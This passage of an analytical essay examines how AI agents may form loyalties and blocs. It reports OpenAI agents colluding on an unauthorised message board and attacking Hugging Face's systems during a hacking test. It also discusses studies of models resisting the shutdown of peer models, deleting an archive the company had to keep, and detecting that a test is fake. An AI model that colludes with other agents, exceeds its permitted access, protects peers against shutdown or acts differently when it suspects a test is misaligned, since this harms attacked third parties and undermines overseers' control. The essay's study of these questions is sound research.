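In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during a test of their hacking abilities. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated and found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them had joined the attack.

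The agents also developed a shared identity. Soffer and colleagues recount from the investigation that the agents called themselves "the swarm" or "the collective" and put strong pressure on each other to follow the group's norms, which sometimes extended to a willingness to die bravely for the collective. Whether the agents felt anything like loyalty is unknown, but they seem to have actually cooperated while using this language.

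Of the items on the checklist for a cleavage, the agents had a common interest in the test, a name for themselves and a place to organise. They had these within days, while European workers took decades to build their unions. But the group didn't last long enough to count as a cleavage. It also seems not to have depended on a conflict with humans, because METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to understand how the test was scored.

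All of the agents belonged to OpenAI, so the incident can't show whether AIs from rival firms would cooperate. It fits the view that cooperation among AIs will mostly stay within firms, but it also fits any view on which AIs cooperate at all, since these agents shared a developer, a task and a message board. About 500 agents did not join the attack. Some may have objected, or they may never have had the chance to join.

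The dividing line ran inside OpenAI, between a group of agents and the people responsible for them. Hugging Face was the victim, but OpenAI hadn't ordered the attack and later moved to contain its own agents, so this wasn't a fight between two developer blocs either. Posner's reasoning about arenas would predict that disputes between humans and AIs appear inside firms first. But the agents' aim was so narrow that "dispute" may be too strong a word.

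The agents in the Hugging Face incident could talk to each other over many steps, and they formed a group without any researcher telling them that they were a swarm. In the studies of conformity and points, researchers announced the groups in the prompt, and the effects were often small. The incident had much larger consequences, so a short quiz may underestimate how strongly groups form among agents that work together for days.

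### Wording, suspicion and small numbers

Prompts can also exaggerate such effects. According to Fortune, research that Google DeepMind published in March 2026 suggested that the wording of prompts had largely produced earlier findings of self-preservation. For example, an instruction to pursue a goal no matter what gives a model a reason to resist shutdown that an ordinary office assistant would lack. The rate of resistance in such a test may therefore reflect the instruction more than the model.

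The peer-protection tests include no instructions to protect anyone, but their setting may still influence the result. A follow-up, *Frontier models resist the shutdown of other models*, explains that the scenarios normally take place at a fictional company called OpenBrain, which is also the name of the firm in *AI 2027* whose AIs secretly work against it. A model trained on *AI 2027* might recognise the name and behave as the AIs in that story do.

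The follow-up includes reruns to check for such problems. Some replace OpenBrain with the model's real developer, so that GPT 5.2 works for OpenAI. Some leave out the part of the prompt that encourages the model to take initiative. Others replace the history of cooperation in trust games with chats about topics like weather and travel. The follow-up also replaces the other AI's file with a database of customer transactions, to test whether a model that saves another model's file is simply reluctant to destroy something valuable.

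Models may also notice that they are being tested. In 16 runs with real software tools, the agents inspected a file that was supposed to contain another model's parameters and found that it was almost entirely zeros. In two of those runs, they also found the program that faked the file's size. The researchers saw no major change in behaviour, but 16 runs is a small sample, and a model may suspect a test without showing any sign of it.

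If a model suspects that a test scenario isn't real, the results could be biased in either direction. The model might behave better than it would in a real firm because it expects to be judged on its obedience, or it might behave worse because it thinks it is in a story about rebellious machines, and protect a peer that it knows doesn't exist. Tests inside ordinary work would help, but a firm can't reasonably threaten hundreds of real employees with dismissal to test its AI.

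On 1,000 questions that the models could answer alone, unlabelled participants misled them 133 times and fellow AIs misled them 174 times. Those 41 extra mistakes would be tolerable for most purposes. But a firm may run thousands of copies of one model, and their biases would not cancel out because all of them would lean the same way. Among a thousand human officials, different prejudices might partly offset each other.

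The 12 models in the conformity study also provide less evidence than 12 unrelated ones would, because they come from only three families, and a quirk of the Qwen line could appear four times. Results from Llama and Qwen models may not hold for Claude or GPT. Even a large and reliable preference on a quiz would not show what an AI would do in a struggle for power, when helping the other side might get it switched off.

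### The missing comparison

None of these studies makes a model choose between another developer's AI and a human from its own firm, the choice on which Karnofsky and Barnett most clearly disagree. A choice between a human and an AI who both belong to the model's firm can't test loyalty to the firm. A choice between its own firm's AI and a competitor's human would not help either, because the model would have reason to favour the AI whether it sided with AIs or with its firm.

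The follow-up on shutdown includes most of what such an experiment would need. In one test, a model has an equally excellent record of cooperation with another AI and with a human called Sarah Chen, but can save only one of two files. One holds the AI's parameters, and the other holds Chen's research data or personal documents, such as visa papers. A second test varies the other AI's family, so a Gemini model may decide about Claude, Llama or a made-up model called Alpha. A third uses the names of real developers. An experiment combining all three could compare how much a model's choices depend on whether the other party is human or AI with how much they depend on which firm it belongs to.

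Lineage needs another comparison, because a competitor may run a descendant of the same model. The table shows which candidate the AI would be expected to choose if only one of the three lines mattered to it and it had cooperated equally well with both.

| The AI can save only one of these | Only the human–AI line matters | Only the firm matters | Only lineage matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human colleague, or competitor's AI from another lineage | Competitor's AI | Human colleague | No preference |
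| Human colleague, or competitor's AI from its own lineage | Competitor's AI | Human colleague | Competitor's AI |
| AI colleague from another lineage, or competitor's AI from its own | No preference | AI colleague | Competitor's AI |

Real models would probably respond to more than one line. If an AI usually saved its human colleague in the first case but the competitor's AI in the second, this would suggest that lineage influenced its choices more than being an AI did. That result would also make open-weight models shared by rival states more worrying. If the AI chose its human colleague both times, that would be good evidence for mixed blocs, at least among models of that generation.

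The researchers would also have to vary how well the AI had worked with each candidate. If the AI chose based on past cooperation, regardless of the labels, none of the three lines would describe its loyalties very well. Firms would still matter indirectly, because colleagues have more chances to cooperate than strangers.

It may be hard to make a model choose between an AI and a human. In some runs of the test with Sarah Chen, models moved the company's files around to make room for both the AI's parameters and Chen's documents. In another run, Gemini 3.1 Pro tried to delete an archive of customer transactions that the company had to keep. A good test would therefore have to include the employer's interests, since a model may protect both colleagues by harming the firm.
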